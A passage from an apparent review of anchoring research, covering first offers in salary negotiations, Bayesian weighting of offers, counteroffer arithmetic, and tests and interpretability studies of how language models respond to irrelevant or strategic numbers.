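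The seller in these experiments was a script that rejected every counteroffer below its opening price for up to four rounds, so the buyers' final counteroffers are only a stand-in for negotiated prices. In three of the four plant conditions, the seller's price was also more than the buyer could pay.

Buyers who received higher offers thought the seller was more powerful, which helped explain their higher counteroffers. They also became angrier, which helped explain why they expected the talks to fail. On the selective accessibility account of anchoring, they should have thought more about the plant's good points, but they reported thinking about them less. People may not be able to observe this process in themselves, and the buyers answered the questions after the bargaining. Even so, the finding suggests that recipients judge the person who made the offer as well as taking in the number.

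Randomly assigning opening offers shows that they affect the price, but not that they distort anyone's valuation. A person's or model's counteroffer may rise with the opening offer because the valuation has changed, because the estimate of what the other side will accept has changed, or to avoid giving offence.

### Precise figures and ranges

*€14,875?!* (2013) proposes that a precise opening offer has more influence than a round one because it seems more plausible. A seller who asks for €14,875 seems to have worked out the price, but may have guessed if the figure is €15,000. Petrowsky and colleagues list two experiments on this by David Loschelder and colleagues. With openings around €140 or €120, the resulting prices differed by 0.21 standard deviations when the openings were round and 0.93 when they were precise. With openings around €1,200 or €900, the differences were 1.06 for round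 openings and 1.72 for precise ones. Each comparison involved about 40 people.

Malia Mason and colleagues (2013) linked the effect of precise offers to what recipients infer about the opener's knowledge. If that is right, precision should work best on people who cannot check the price. Precision may not matter much outside bargaining, since *Anchoring in Payment* found that it had no effect when people chose how much to pay. A precise figure can also suggest that the opener won't change the price, which might deter some buyers from making an offer.

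Negotiators can also open with a range, such as a seller asking "$7,200 to $7,600" for a car. In five studies reported in *Tandem anchoring*, Ames and Mason found that both ends of the range often influenced the recipient, even though a buyer could ignore everything except the lower price. Recipients used both numbers to guess the seller's reservation price. The range also affected how low a counteroffer they thought they could politely make.

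A seller who wants $7,200 can ask for a range that starts at that price, such as $7,200 to $7,600 (a bolstering range), or one that extends above and below it, such as $7,000 to $7,400 (a bracketing range). In live negotiations, bolstering ranges led to prices that were 0.56 standard deviations better than those from bracketing ranges, but also to more failed talks. So a candidate who wants $125,000 might ask for $125,000 to $132,000 rather than $118,000 to $132,000.

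The wording of an offer may also matter. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (2019) distinguishes between proposals that stress what the recipient will get and those that stress what the recipient must give up. As the title suggests, people resist the second kind more. By this logic, a candidate who wants $125,000 would do better to say what they will bring to the job for that salary than to demand it.

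### Offers that offend

Most studies of final prices leave out negotiations that ended without a deal. This makes extreme openings look better than they are, because the worst result for the person who made the first offer is missing from the data.

*Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012), by Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues, found in two experiments that extreme first offers offend recipients and cause some to walk away. Petrowsky and colleagues found the same tendency across seven studies. Ambitious first offers increased failed talks by the equivalent of 0.42 standard deviations and lowered recipients' satisfaction by 0.40. Neither result showed much sign of publication bias, though seven studies is a small number.

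Whether a higher opening is worth the risk depends on what a failed negotiation costs. Suppose opening at $125,000 instead of $115,000 would raise the candidate's expected salary from $110,000 to $114,000 if there is a deal. The fallback is the other firm's $100,000. If the lower opening never ended the talks, the higher one would be worthwhile as long as the chance p that it ended them satisfied

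(1 − p) × $114,000 + p × $100,000 > $110,000

This gives a p below about 29%. The tolerable risk would be much smaller for someone with no other offer and savings to last a month.

Failed talks also waste time. In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, Maaravi and colleagues studied negotiators who could make one deal after another in a market. Those who opened aggressively made less profit overall because of failed talks and delays. A reputation for hard bargaining can also hurt, since later counterparts may bargain hard in return.

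A generous first offer can build trust. *In Generous Offers I Trust* reports four field and laboratory studies with 3,742 people. Recipients of generous first offers were more willing to make themselves economically vulnerable to the other side. This might matter more to an employer, who has to work with the candidate after the negotiation, than to someone selling a second-hand car.

An ambitious first offer can leave the opener worse off even if the recipient doesn't walk out. Neil Fassina and Glen Whyte (2014) studied the flinch, a visible show of shock at the other side's proposal. According to results listed by Petrowsky and colleagues, first movers ended up 0.95 standard deviations worse off than second movers when the recipient flinched, and the two did about equally well when the recipient did not.

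Evidence from real negotiations is scarce. Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 came from one-time encounters. Students in a classroom don't lose a job when talks fail or have to deal with the other party afterward. The experiments therefore give little idea of how much an actual employer gains by naming a low salary first.

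### When it is better to wait

An opening offer can reveal what the person making it wants. Suppose a candidate and an employer both want the candidate to work in Boston, but neither knows that the other does. If the candidate opens by asking for Boston and $125,000, the employer can pretend that Boston is a problem and ask for a lower salary in return for agreeing to it, even though the employer wanted Boston anyway.

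In *The first-mover disadvantage*, Loschelder and colleagues found that people who made the first offer did better when the parties disagreed on every issue, as in other studies, but worse when the offer revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue. Self-interested recipients were more likely than cooperative ones to exploit that information.

The same group's *The Information-anchoring model of first-offers* combines the two effects. An opening number pulls the outcome toward itself, which usually helps the person who made the offer, but any preferences the offer reveals can help the recipient. In one experiment, first movers did better by 0.90 standard deviations when their offers revealed no preferences, and worse by 1.24 when the offers revealed their priorities. Each comparison had a sample of only 21.

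Despite these reversals, waiting is not always better in complicated negotiations. In their meta-analysis, Petrowsky and colleagues found that first movers did slightly better on average, by 0.28 standard deviations, across studies with shared interests or room for trades, although this could be chance. The candidate in the Boston example could also open with a salary and discuss the location later.

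The other danger is asking for too little. A candidate who has no competing offer and doesn't know what the job pays might open by asking for $92,000 when the employer was about to offer $95,000. The employer accepts at once, and the candidate's anchor has set the salary $3,000 below what the employer was about to offer. Oesch and Galinsky report that people whose first offers are accepted immediately tend to be dissatisfied and become less willing to make the first offer the next time.

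In *When your anchor sinks your boat* (2017), Maaravi and Aharon Levy argue that moving second can be better, even when price is the only issue, if one side knows much more than the other. The uninformed side risks naming a bad number. The informed side may also gain by waiting, because it might be offered more than it would have dared to ask for. Yuan Jiang and Zhenzhong Ma (2019) also found that first movers did worse, by 0.91 standard deviations, in an experiment with a sample of 34.

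According to Columbia Business School, Galinsky advises negotiators to know what the market pays, what the deal is worth to the other side, and what it is worth to themselves before they make a first offer. The job candidate can look up the market rate and work out what the job is worth to them, but will usually have to guess what the deal is worth to the employer. If the employer makes the first offer, it gives the candidate a clue to that value, and the candidate will need to keep the $125,000 target in mind while deciding how much to rely on it.

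## When moving toward a number is reasonable and when it is an error

A first offer should shift a candidate's estimate of what a job is worth more if the offer is a reliable clue, and less if the candidate was already sure of the estimate. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the shift, and a shift is an error to the extent that it is larger or smaller than that.

### How much weight a number deserves

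Call the estimate before seeing the number m, and its variance s². (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error.) The new number x is a signal whose error has variance t². If both errors follow bell curves and are unrelated, and the signal is right on average, the best estimate is

New estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = s² ÷ (s² + t²)

The weight w is how far the estimate should move toward the new number, as a share of the distance between them. Suppose the candidate's estimate of $120,000 has a standard deviation of $10,000, and offers typically miss a job's value by about $20,000. Then w is 100 million ÷ (100 million + 400 million), or 0.2. The offer of $95,000 is $25,000 below the estimate, so the estimate should fall by a fifth of that, to $115,000.

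A random number is unrelated to the value of the job, so its weight w is 0 and any shift toward it is an error. Some shift toward an informative anchor is correct. If a high and a low anchor are equally reliable, the ideal anchoring index is w itself. The estate agents' index of about 0.4 would have been right if the correct weight for the listing price was 0.4. The German legal professionals had a similar index, but their anchors came from dice, so it should have been 0.

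Researchers rarely know s and t, but they can sometimes measure how reliable a number is. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, did this for a question that financial advisers ask, about how much risk a client is willing to take. In a US panel, 41% of households chose a different answer two years later. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and other facts about the household predicted 21% of the variation in answers. The weight that the answer deserves, relative to what those other facts predict, is therefore

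w = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Bakshi and colleagues asked seven current models what share of a client's savings to put in stocks, given the client's answer to a risk question. Some prompts included a note that answers to this question are very reliable. Without the note, the models' advice still responded to the answer 77% to 100% as strongly as it did with the note, whereas the formula gives 33%. This comparison assumes the models took the answer at full value when the note was there, which is hard to verify. The result also depends on how much of the change in people's answers was noise. If the answer's true reliability were 0.8 instead of 0.47, six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right.

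Giving a signal less weight only helps if the estimate falls back on something sensible. When the prompt warned that the answers were unreliable, most of the models relied on them less but moved toward a generic middle allocation. Clients who had refused to take any risk got an average recommendation of 22% in stocks, up from 4%. A salary adviser would be making the same mistake if it discounted the employer's offer and fell back on the national average wage instead of its estimate for the particular job.

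### Allowing for the employer's motive

The formula assumes that the signal is right on average. An opening offer usually isn't, because the employer wants to pay less. Suppose employers open $15,000 below a job's value on average. An offer of $95,000 is then what one would expect for a job worth $110,000, so $110,000 is the number to put into the formula:

$120,000 + 0.2 × ($110,000 − $120,000) = $118,000

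An adviser that takes the offer at face value arrives at $115,000, so it moves two and a half times as far as it should. The mistake costs more when the adviser knows less about the job:

| Standard deviation of the estimate before the offer | Weight w | Estimate if the offer is taken at face value | Estimate after correcting for a $15,000 discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.06 | $118,500 | $119,400 |
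| $10,000 | 0.20 | $115,000 | $118,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.50 | $107,500 | $115,000 |
| $40,000 | 0.80 | $100,000 | $112,000 |

If employers usually opened $30,000 below what a job was worth, an offer of $95,000 would suggest the job was worth $125,000, and the estimate should rise slightly, to $121,000. So even a valuation can reasonably move away from the anchor.

Nobody knows the discount exactly, and employers differ, which makes the offer a less reliable signal. If this uncertainty raised the offer's standard deviation from $20,000 to $25,000, w would fall to about 0.14 and the estimate would be about $118,600. The employer is certainly willing to pay at least $95,000, but the candidate already thought there was less than a 1% chance that the job was worth less than that, so knowing this changes the estimate very little.

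Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, worked out how a strategic adviser can exploit someone who takes its number at face value. In the simplest version of their model, an adviser who wants to move the listener's estimate from m to a goal g should state

Stated number = g + (t² ÷ s²) × (g − m)

In the salary example, t² ÷ s² is 4. An employer who wanted the candidate to think the job was worth $115,000 would name $115,000 − 4 × $5,000, or $95,000, which is the offer the candidate received. Lowering the estimate to $110,000 would require an offer of $70,000. The less weight the listener gives the number, the more the person naming it has to exaggerate. A real candidate who got an offer of $70,000 might take the other firm's $100,000 instead. A real candidate can also allow for the employer's motive, which the listener in this model never does.

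*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that people discount advice from biased advisers too little, even when the advisers disclose the conflict of interest. Disclosure can also make the advice worse, because advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning.

Language models have some ability to allow for motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared them with a rational standard in which a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

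Speaker's reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's own gain

Here λ is 0 for a purely selfish speaker and 1 for a purely altruistic one. A listener who has some idea of λ and of the speaker's incentives can infer how good the recommended option probably is. Models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine from people who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. The judgments of non-reasoning models correlated with the rational standard at above 0.78, while those of reasoning models correlated at between 0.32 and 0.72.

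Wu and colleagues then gave models 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, and the correlation fell below 0.2, partly because other details in the transcripts distracted the models from the speaker's incentives. A prompt that emphasized those incentives brought the judgments much closer to the standard. A model may overlook an employer's motive just as easily when a user pastes in a long, friendly email with an offer in the fourth paragraph. Current models may do better, but a high correlation doesn't show that a model discounts by the right amount, since a model that always made half the correct discount could still have a correlation of 1.

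### From an estimate to a counteroffer

A good estimate of the job's value does not settle what to ask for. If the two sides are likely to meet halfway between the first offer and the counteroffer, the candidate can work backwards from the target price:

Counteroffer = 2 × target price − first offer

For a target of $120,000 and an offer of $95,000, this gives a counteroffer of $145,000. The earlier target of $125,000 would give $155,000. If the employer had opened at $85,000, the candidate would need to ask for $155,000 to end up at $120,000. The best counteroffer therefore rises by a dollar for every dollar the offer falls, even though the estimate of the job's value should fall slightly.

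There is good evidence that negotiators often meet halfway. In *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024) studied records of real bargaining over used cars, insurance claims, houses, trade tariffs, rickshaw rides, eBay purchases and payments on a Spanish game show. In every setting, an unusually large number of offers fell exactly halfway between the previous two. For example, a seller who had asked for $200 and been offered $160 would often propose $180. The other side was more likely to accept these halfway offers. An earlier version, *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston and colleagues, 2021), reports that people accepted the midpoint more often than offers slightly more generous to them.

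However, none of the seven settings involved salaries, and although halfway was the most common concession, people in most settings moved less than half of the way toward the other side's last offer on average. In the insurance negotiations they typically moved 30% to 40% of the way. If the employer closed only 40% of the gap and the bargaining stopped there, the candidate would have to ask for $157,500 to get $120,000. Asking for that much is risky, because sellers were less likely to split the difference when the buyer's offer was extremely low. In the salary example, even $145,000 is above the employer's ceiling of $130,000, and the candidate has no way of knowing that. The candidate should treat the result of the halfway formula as a starting point and ask for less if failed talks would do them serious harm.

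All this makes the recommended counteroffer a poor measure of anchoring. Suppose a model with a fixed target of $120,000 follows the halfway formula, and a researcher gives it offers of $90,000 and $110,000. It recommends countering with $150,000 and $130,000 respectively. The anchoring index is

($130,000 − $150,000) ÷ ($110,000 − $90,000) = −1

Huang and colleagues took the absolute value, which would turn this score of −1 into a 1, the same score as a model that copies the anchor.

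The test can also miss a distorted valuation. A model that takes the $95,000 at face value may lower its valuation to $115,000, use that as the target and recommend asking for $135,000. If it would have recommended opening at $130,000 without an offer, its recommendation has gone up, so the test shows no pull toward the anchor.

### What a sound test needs

Tests of negotiation advice should use separate questions for the value of the job, a sensible target price and a counteroffer. Each question should have its own session, because a figure the model has already written, such as "$115,000", becomes an anchor for its later answers.

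Each of these questions needs an unanchored baseline, repeated enough times to show how much the answers vary by chance. Bakshi and colleagues found that the recommended share of stocks moved by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points when they sent the same prompt twice. It moved by 24 to 35 points when the client's answer changed, so chance could not explain the larger shift.

The anchors should come in pairs, one above the baseline and one below. With only a low anchor, a researcher cannot distinguish a model that follows anchors from one that becomes more cautious whenever an offer appears. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set the anchors by multiplying and dividing the true answer by 1.5. For a job worth $120,000, that gives $180,000 and $80,000. These are not equally far away in dollars, so Jhang calculated the index from logarithms,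 which treat the two ratios as equal:

Log anchoring index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) ÷ (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

A test should also attribute the same numbers to different sources. Jhang presented each anchor both as the output of a random number generator and as a figure from a reliable reference source. Jhang's measure of source selectivity is the index for the reliable version minus the index for the random version. A model that is unsure of the answer and responds to the evidence should have a positive score. A model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore both versions, and the "reliable" figures in this experiment were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

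The test for negotiation also needs a version in which the other side supplies the number. Suppose $95,000 appears as a random number, as an employer's opening offer, and as the result of an unbiased salary survey with a standard deviation of $10,000. Under the assumptions used so far, the right estimates are $120,000, $118,000 and $107,500. A model that answered $115,000 each time would be wrong in all three cases, even though its average error would be close to zero.

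Calculating those right answers requires values for s, t and the employer's usual discount. Comparing the model's unanchored estimates with actual pay for many jobs would give a better value for s than the spread of its repeated answers, because a model can answer $120,000 every time and still be off by $30,000. Records of opening offers for similar jobs could provide estimates of the discount and t. Another approach is to use a source of known accuracy. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) uses advice that is right 80% of the time, for example, and reports that a model reacted more strongly to opposing advice than an ideal reasoner would.

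### When the anchor is the only number available

One objection to anchoring tests is that a model that knows nothing about a quantity is right to use the only number in the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) accepts that this may apply to an experiment in which a model ignored anchors on familiar facts but almost copied them for invented quantities.

The updating formula supports relying heavily on the offer when an adviser has little information about the job, but not taking it at face value. If the standard deviation of the candidate's estimate were $100,000 instead of $10,000, the weight on the offer would be 0.96. But the adviser can still allow for employers opening low. After correcting for the $15,000 discount, it should estimate about $110,000, not $95,000.

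The objection is weaker still when the prompt makes clear that the number is random. A random number carries no information about the quantity, so it is no basis for an answer, even when the model has no other information. Copying it may do little harm if the model has no better estimate, but a precise answer can make the user think it is based on evidence.

Bose suggests testing the model on questions it knows different amounts about. For salaries, these could range from nurses in a large city, to an unusual engineering specialism, to a job title the researcher made up. A rational model should move further toward a credible number when its own estimates are less accurate, and should not move toward a random number however little it knows. If it moves as far for the nurses as for the made-up job, lack of knowledge cannot explain the movement.

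The objection also applies only to the estimate. An adviser whose only evidence is the $95,000 has no basis for recommending a counteroffer close to it. The adviser would help the candidate more by giving a wide range for the job's value and asking what similar jobs pay.

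## Tests with irrelevant numbers on language models

Any shift that a random number causes in a model's answer is an error, and researchers have tested language models for such shifts since the early 2020s. Recent models often avoid these shifts when they can answer the question correctly without the number, but much less often when they can't.

### Early results

In 2022, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt reported that language models made several errors resembling human biases, including anchoring. According to Huang and colleagues, Jones and Steinhardt altered existing prompts to provoke failures and mainly measured how much accuracy fell. A drop in accuracy shows that a prompt can make a model less accurate, but not how far the model's estimate moves toward a number.

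A year later, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found no anchoring in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They reasoned that the answers to the usual trivia questions were probably in GPT-3's training data, so they asked for the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols, which it could not have memorised. The model had to complete a few lines of code. One line set a variable to the anchor, a random number from 10 to 29 or from 71 to 90. In the next line, GPT-3 had to fill in the length of the string.

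Over 840 queries, the average estimate was 41.5 after a small anchor and 41.3 after a large one. In another version, the anchor was the length of a different string, which the code gave first. Estimates then averaged 45.8 after small anchors and 42.0 after large ones, the opposite of an anchoring effect. The small and large anchors differed by 61 on average, so the anchoring index was about −0.06.

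This result is less surprising because the prompt never asked GPT-3 to compare the string with the anchor, and people also show little or no anchoring on numbers they merely see. The prompt also contained the string, so the model had direct evidence of its length, while an adviser has no comparable evidence when it has to price a job.

### SynAnchors and AnchorBench

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a larger test of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote candidate questions in the style of a few human-written examples. People then filtered them, looked up the true answers and tried to keep only questions that common models could not already answer.

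Sixty are comparison questions like the one about Norway's fjords, and the other 40 open with a slot machine's number, like the one about the pelican. The researchers counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the range they give for people. They counted a slot-machine question as anchored if the number changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

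These are the results for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Index on comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

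The larger models and the reasoning models did better, especially on the slot-machine questions. On the comparison questions, even the best models' answers shifted a fair amount, though some of that shift may be sensible, because a number in a question can look like a hint.

The slot-machine column probably exaggerates anchoring in the smallest models. A 20% change in either direction counts as anchoring, so a model whose answers vary erratically, or move away from the number, can score as anchored. But a model with an index of 0.3 on a comparison question counts as unaffected, although its answers move almost a third as far as the anchors do.

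In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) found that hints consistently biased the stronger models they tested, so greater capability does not guarantee resistance to anchoring. AnchorBench, a newer benchmark by Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues (2026), separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang describes it as doing this across several pathways through the prompt.

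### Six recent configurations

Jhang ran the most recent test in October and November 2026. It covered six configurations, each a model with a setting for how much it reasons. They were OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high setting, and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B ran with reasoning switched off.

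The anchoring part used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. Each question had a version without an anchor and versions with the high and low anchors described earlier, both random and "reliable".

Each version also came in two answer formats. One asked for a single number. The other asked for five estimates, each weighted by how likely the model thought it was, and a program took the weighted average. In another part of the study, for example, GPT-6.1 estimated how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the 2% it gave when asked for one number.

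With single answers, GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices for the random anchors. Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, close to copying them. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so on Jhang's logarithmic scale, an index of 0.946 means that the estimates differed by a factor of about 2.15. For a job worth $120,000, that is like answering $82,000 after the low anchor and $176,000 after the high one.

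Asking for five estimates had opposite effects in the two open models:

| Model | Index, one estimate | High estimate ÷ low estimate | Index, five weighted estimates | High estimate ÷ low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 2.15 | 0.338 | 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 1.03 | 0.197 | 1.17 |

One possible explanation is that the request forces a model to write down numbers it would otherwise have left out. If the model would have repeated the anchor, the extra numbers dilute the anchor's effect. If it would have given the right answer, it now has to produce four more numbers, and the anchor is already in the prompt. The experiment was not designed to test this.

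The figures in the table are averages, with no formal test of the difference. Jhang did register some tests in advance. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, these detected neither a pull from the random anchors nor an effect of the answer format. For gpt-oss-120b, they detected no pull with single answers. With 50 questions, the tests could have missed small effects.

GPT-6.1 and both Gemini configurations had no registered anchoring tests, because they already gave too many correct answers in a trial run. This limits what we can conclude from their results about resistance to anchors.

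The five-estimate format was just as uneven on other tasks. In one, the prompt revealed what had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error by 10.7 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a follow-up on probability problems, almost all of the added error came from asking the model for weights rather than from using them to average its estimates. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points, while applying them to estimates the model had already written changed it by about 0.05 points.

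### Knowledge and certainty

The low index for gpt-oss-120b depends heavily on the questions. In September 2026, Bose tested the same model on general knowledge and on made-up quantities, such as facts about invented commodities. The median index was exactly 0 in all six conditions on general knowledge, but it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 on the made-up quantities, where the anchors seemed to determine the answers almost completely.

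The six conditions varied the model's instructions. Some prompts announced that this was a study of anchoring, and some gave the model an agreeable or a sceptical personality. Neither change made much difference. This matters because models have been trained on accounts of the famous experiments and might recognise the setup and give the expected result. That seemed to happen elsewhere in the study, when gpt-oss-120b judged the lengths of lines after several scripted participants had given the same wrong answer. It never gave that answer unless the prompt named the experiment, in which case it did so 83% of the time.

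The medians also don't reflect a few extremely large answers. In 3% to 4% of the trials with invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

Copying the only number available may be reasonable, as the previous section explained. Cases where a model knows something but not enough are harder. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) asked whether a model resists an anchor because its answer is correct or because it is confident in that answer.

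Researchers put 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured the probability the models assigned to each of nine possible answers, both with no anchor and after a low or high number from a slot machine. For a question about Gandhi's age at death, the slot machine stopped on 64 or 79, and the possible answers ran from 64 to 79.

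They defined certainty as the highest probability that the model gave to any answer without an anchor, and accuracy as how close its average answer was to the truth. To measure the effect of the anchor they used the total variation distance:

Total variation distance = ½ × the sum over all answers of |probability with the anchor − probability without it|

The distance between a model's answer probabilities with and without the anchor is the share of the probability that moves from some answers to others. Suppose a model answers 70, 74 or 78 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the anchor changes these to 30%, 30% and 40%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, because a fifth of the probability has moved from 70 to 78.

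The distance was 0.037 lower on average for each standard deviation increase in certainty, or 0.052 lower in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Once the analysis included certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference to the slot machine's effect (p = 0.48), so confident models were about as resistant even when they were wrong. The main results held when the researchers expanded the set to 99 questions.

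Part of this link may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor always reduces the odds of a model's most likely answer by the same factor. If it lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, it would lower one of 95% only to about 87%. The anchor may therefore be acting just as strongly on a confident model, even though that model's answers move less.

Certainty was a more consistent predictor in models trained further after the initial stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. For the two models without further training, the pooled coefficient was −0.012, which chance could easily explain. It was about −0.084 for models trained to follow instructions and −0.066 for models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

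Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors moved more probability than low ones, but their distance measure does not show the direction of the shift. In the instruction-trained models, only 50% to 64% of the shifts after a low anchor went toward it, compared with 78% to 86% after a high one. In the experiment by Owusu and colleagues described earlier, the high anchor had the stronger effect in three models and the low anchor in the fourth. People deciding how much to pay respond more to low anchors. Job candidates usually face a low number, and these findings do not establish that low offers have less influence.

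### Judgements with no correct answer to recall

Most of these questions have a true answer that a model might know, but the question of how long a prison sentence should be does not, which makes it more like a question about salary. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the German dice experiment for Jev, a model that doesn't write text but returns scores and probabilities for other software to use. The prompt gave the total from a roll of two dice, described a shoplifting case, and asked for a sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. They collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12.

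The average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. That is an index of 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for the legal professionals. Some of the gap may come from the procedure, because the professionals first had to compare the sentence with the dice total and Jev did not. The averages fell slightly between totals of 2 and 4 before rising.

Jev's answers moved little even though its own measure of confidence was very low, never averaging more than 17.6%. Uncertainty allows an anchor to affect an answer, but evidently does not determine how far the answer moves.

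Models' answers shifted more when the prompt presented a random number as somebody's opinion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts said the text was a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with this note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's ratings barely changed.

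Nothing in the models' input showed that the earlier scores were random, so some movement in the ratings was reasonable. The movement also may not have been anchoring in the usual sense. In a closer analysis, adding an earlier score changed the ratings a lot, but changing that score from one low value to another made little further difference. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. It looks more like a general markdown for work that has already failed a review. An adviser could similarly become more cautious after any low offer, whether the employer had named $85,000 or $95,000.

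### Inside the model

Researchers need access to a model's internals to see how an anchor affects its computation, so they have mostly studied small open models. Their findings may not hold for leading models.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes internal values, called activations, for every token, and the next layer uses them. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and other parts process each token separately. Somewhere in these layers, information from "the slot machine stopped on 79" reaches the point where the model produces its answer.

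Huang and colleagues looked for this influence with activation patching. They ran the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then ran the corrupted prompt again with some activations copied from the clean run. If copying the activations for one token at one layer restores the answer from the clean run, those activations matter to the result.

In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. The model's own answer to the comparison question hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, arising while the model is still working out the basic meaning of the text. The evidence is thin because they examined one model on ten questions, all chosen for having already shown anchoring.

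The anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where the model's answers showed little anchoring. This could mean that other considerations had diluted the number's influence, but a model's written reasoning is not a direct record of its internal computation.

Valencia-Clavijo measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the probabilities of the answers, without looking at activations. The prompt had four parts: a scene such as a spinner stopping, a comparison, the question and the anchor. Each part can be present or absent, which gives 16 possible prompts. These form eight pairs that differ only in whether the anchor is present. The average difference within the pairs is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure that political theorists first used for voting power.

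Across six small models, the typical gap between answers after anchors of 10 and 65 was 7.17 percentage points. That is an index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original experiment with people, which used different questions. The Banzhaf values often did not match the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, for instance, the higher anchor usually raised the estimates but contributed less to the probabilities.

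This mismatch can arise because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%. An anchor that made every answer more probable by the same factor would have a high average contribution without favouring large answers over small ones. The method therefore shows whether the anchor affects the model's output, but is a poor guide to whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

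Owusu and colleagues gave the most detailed account in June 2026, when they mapped the connections between a model's parts. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and tracked the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the anchor. A narrower gap means the model is closer to preferring the anchor to the correct answer. The model has far too many connections to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated each connection's importance from how much small changes in it would affect the gap.

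They then checked the estimates by running the prompt without the anchor, keeping only the most important connections as they were, and replacing everything else with activations from the anchored run. If the chosen connections carry the effect, the model should still behave as though it had never seen the anchor. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method recovered between 92% and 97% of the difference between the two runs. Methods that selected whole parts of the model instead of connections recovered at most 71%. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend more on connections between parts than on a few "biased" parts.

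Low and high anchors affected the models through similar routes. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections chosen for one direction worked almost as well for the other. Training a model to follow instructions changed the routes more than switching the anchor's direction did. In one test with low anchors, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference in the original Qwen model, but the same number taken from its instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. A repair designed for one version of a model might therefore fail on another.

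The location of the important connections also varied by model family. They were concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models but were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. The Llama result fits the shallow anchoring effect that Huang and colleagues found in a model from the same family, but that shallowness may be specific to Llama.

Shalankin (2026) placed numbers on images and asked six models to judge image quality. The numbers changed the judgements 2.5 times as much as severe damage to the image did. The layers where the number was easiest to detect were not the ones that best predicted image quality, and models differed in how early they combined the two kinds of information.

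### Prices and salaries

A salary falls between a known fact and an invented quantity, because a model has read a great deal about what engineers earn but can't look up the value of a particular job at a particular firm. Recent models' near-zero anchoring scores come mostly from questions whose answers they could know, so the scores probably overstate how well these models would resist irrelevant numbers when valuing a job. The most helpful test here would be the one Bose proposed, which varies how much a model knows about the answer, but Bose has not yet run it.

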